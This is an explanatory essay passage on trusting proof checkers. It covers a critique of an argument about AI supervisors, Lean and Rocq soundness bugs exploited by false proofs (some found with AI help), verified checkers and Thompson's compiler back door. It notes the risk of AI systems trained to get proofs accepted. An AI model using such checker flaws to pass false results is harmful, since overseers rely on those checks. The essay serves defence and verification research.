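The premise that supervisors modify themselves has even less support. His argument about weak supervisors, if it worked, would show that a supervisor has to be Turing-complete, but it gives no reason for the supervisor to rewrite its own code. Designers can store that code where no program can change it. By his own results, a system that no longer changes what it computes may have a lasting certificate. He calls such systems narrow, but a program whose code never changes can still learn by storing its observations and using them later.

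Even with both premises, the conclusion doesn't follow for a particular supervisor, because undecidability applies only to a class of programs. In his own example, the safety property is "halts on every input", and the modification makes a program run for ever on every input except 0. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether this modification affects the property. Yet the answer is obvious for the program that returns its input, which always halts before the modification and doesn't afterwards. His proof relies on this fact.

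Designers can also control how a system changes:

```
1  receive a new version and a proof that it is safe
2  if the checker accepts the proof: install the new version
3  otherwise: keep the old version
```

If the original version is safe, the checker is sound, and the system can't alter the checker or these three lines, then every later version is safe. The system also avoids another danger Gumbau Mezquita describes, that of running a version before the checker has reached a verdict. But it must pause for each check and give up any improvement for which it can't find a proof. He treats such drawbacks as evidence that safety and generality conflict. They may well be serious, but they don't establish the impossibility his theorem claims.

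Gödel's theorem becomes relevant again if the system may also replace the checker. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that the system would need to prove that everything its theory proves is true before it could approve a new checker using the same theory. Martin Löb's theorem implies that no consistent theory of this kind can prove this about itself in general. It can prove the weaker claim that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could also have accepted.

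Gumbau Mezquita's result is still a useful warning about supervisors that work by sampling. If a second AI reads some of a first AI's outputs, and a third reads some of the second's verdicts, the two supervisors can miss anything outside their samples.

### A small kernel, and several of them

In practice, people who build proof assistants end the chain of verifiers with a program small enough to examine closely. In the 1970s, Robin Milner designed a system in which only a small part of the code, now known as the *kernel*, could create theorems. The rest of the system can search for proofs by any method, because the kernel rejects invalid ones.

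The kernel may still contain errors, so some systems have more than one. Lean (2026) lists a reference kernel in C++, two in Rust (nanoda and nanobruijn), and one in Lean itself (lean4lean). Anyone can write another and submit it to a public site that compares kernels.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Two of these kernels, the official one and a week-old version of nanoda, accepted the disproof.

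Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the failure in a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users can define data types with parameters, such as "list of numbers", where "numbers" is the parameter. For some nested definitions, the official kernel built an auxiliary type and lost any parameter that the type's contents didn't mention, without ever checking it. Someone could hide a malformed expression in that parameter and use it to derive a contradiction. The old version of nanoda did check the parameter, but it accepted the hidden expression because of an unrelated bug in how it handled expressions that extract one part of a record.

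The developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the bug report on 28 July, and nanoda's maintainers had already fixed theirs a week earlier. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these types is a port of the official code. This is a shared flaw in the terms of the table above, so running lean4lean as a third checker would not have helped.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users have to keep both kernels up to date. This is reasonable, though the case also shows that multiplying the checkers' small probabilities of failure means little when a proof targets both. Kumar believes the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models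 had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

The developers kept the case as a permanent kernel test, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

### Other ways to get a false theorem accepted

Three days before Kumar's "disproof", Lean's developers had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker has to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The developers therefore recommend that people who receive proofs from untrusted sources use a separate tool called comparator. Comparator protected against Hulin's bug, but the developers confirmed that it did not protect against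 the Collatz bug. A later release fixed several more bugs, and the developers warned that comparator catches some of them only when used with an external checker such as nanoda.

Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, had similar trouble. A proof in Rocq is a kind of program, and a program that never halts could pass as a proof of anything. The kernel can't always decide whether a program halts, so its *guard checker* accepts a function only if the text shows in certain simple ways that it halts. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703* describes a bug that made the checker accept some functions that never halt. The bug appeared in Coq 8.20 in 2024 and remained until Rocq 9.2.0, so people were using affected versions throughout 2025.

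Rocq also assigns levels, called *universes*, to its types, which prevents paradoxes such as a collection of all collections. A user can switch this check off inside one module. According to OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close*, the kernel left the check off after the module ended, while the command that displays the setting showed it as on. A user could then prove a contradiction without extra axioms, and OSV notes that Rocq's command for listing a theorem's assumptions reported nothing wrong.

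VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions omits unsafe universe checking* describes another gap in the Print Assumptions command, which allows an unsafe step to be hidden from it. Rocq's standalone checker, coqchk, rejects the resulting file, so a second program does help here.

Coq's public list of critical bugs goes back to version 8.0. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues estimated in 2020 that people had found about one a year on average.

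Errors outside the kernel can matter as well, because a user who sees a proof marked as correct is relying on more code than the kernel. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a very short proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited an error in a low-level function that extracts parts of text strings. The security company found the error while testing GPT-5.6 for code review, and stresses that the kernel's own reasoning was not at fault.

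The same is true of someone who runs a verified program. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, a post that bumbledraven (2026) shared on a forum, describes two faults in a program with a Lean proof. One let an attacker make the program unusable, which the specification didn't forbid. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports Lean programs while they run. The proof assumed this code was correct.

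Most of these bugs are hard to trigger by accident. Ordinary use of Lean can't trigger the Collatz bug, for instance, because the part of the system that reads definitions rejects the malformed expression before it reaches the kernel. The bug therefore poses little risk to mathematicians who check their own work. The risk is greater for anyone who accepts thousands of proofs from AI systems trained to get proofs accepted.

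### Checkers with a proof of their own

Proving that a checker follows its rules would reveal the kind of error that let the Collatz proof through. Several groups have worked on such proofs.

Jared Davis completed Milawa in 2009, designing it as a series of increasingly powerful checkers. The first is simple enough for people to inspect. It checks a proof that the second accepts only statements the first could also have proved. The second then does the same for the third, and so on. Löb's theorem permits this modest guarantee. The later checkers can take much larger steps, but they can prove only what the first could prove with enough time.

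In 2014, Magnus Myreen and Davis used another proof assistant, HOL4, to show that Milawa is sound down to the machine code that runs it. Kumar, who later published the false Collatz proof, worked on a similar project called Candle.

| Checker | What the proof covers | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Milawa | Every theorem it accepts is true, including the effects of its runtime and machine code | HOL4, and a model of the processor |
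| Candle (2022), a version of HOL Light | The same, for HOL Light's richer logic | HOL4, a model of the processor, and the existence of sufficiently large sets |
| MetaRocq, a checker for most of Rocq's core, written in Rocq | It accepts a proof exactly when the rules allow it | Computations in Rocq's logic always end, and the guard checker is right |
| Lean4lean | In 2024, only the first steps of a proof that it follows Lean's rules | Everything not yet proved |

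MetaRocq's developers had to assume that computations always end, because this implies that Rocq's logic is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem Rocq can't prove its own consistency. They could in principle verify the guard checker, which is just code. Until version 9.2.0, Rocq accepted some functions that never end, which got past this unverified checker.

Candle's correctness proof depends on HOL4, whose own kernel has no such proof. The proof reduces the risk of accepting a false theorem, even though HOL4 must still be trusted. An error in Candle's code could let a false theorem through only if HOL4 also had an error that happened to conceal it, which is unlikely for an accidental bug.

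### A compiler that hides its own sabotage

Reading a checker's source code is not enough to trust it if the compiler can't be trusted. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 how someone could sabotage a compiler without leaving a trace in its source code. The attacker changes the compiler so that it inserts a back door whenever it compiles a certain program, such as the one that asks for passwords. The attacker also makes it insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker can then restore the original source code, and anyone who compiles it with the sabotaged compiler gets another sabotaged compiler. The same trick could make a proof checker accept a particular false theorem.

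David A. Wheeler developed a test for this called *diverse double-compiling*. The suspect compiler is a binary file, A, supposedly produced by compiling its source code, S, with itself. The test also requires an unrelated compiler, T.

1. Compile S with T to get a compiler X.
2. Compile S with X to get a compiler Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X will differ from A because T translates programs into different instructions, but if T compiles S correctly, X behaves as S prescribes. Y is therefore exactly what an untampered version of the compiler produces from its own source. A must be identical to Y unless it contains hidden code that is not in S.

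The test requires the compiler to always produce the same output from the same source. T may have bugs or even back doors, as long as it translates S correctly and doesn't contain the same sabotage. Like a second kernel, T is useful because it differs from the compiler being tested. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the test to the widely used compiler GCC and showed that the test detects a deliberately sabotaged Lisp compiler.

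A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so a back door in the source would go undetected. Candle avoids much of the problem because a verified compiler, running inside HOL4's logic, produces its machine code together with a proof that the code is correct, and no ordinary compiler translates the checker.

### What is left to trust

Suppose two up-to-date and independently written checkers have accepted the proof of a theorem. Its trusted base still includes the following:

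| Still in the trusted base | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|
| The axioms are consistent | Long use, or a proof in a stronger theory |
| The checkers have no errors that the same false proof can exploit | Verified checkers, and kernels that share no code |
| The compilers and runtimes are honest and correct | Diverse double-compiling, and verified compilers |
| The processor and memory worked during the check | Repeating the check on different hardware |
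| The formal statement means what its readers think | Reading the statement and its definitions |

Thousands of people rely on the same axioms, kernels, compilers and processors, and when one of them finds a fault and reports it, as happened with the Collatz proof, the others benefit. But the formal statement is new with every theorem, so somebody has to read it each time.
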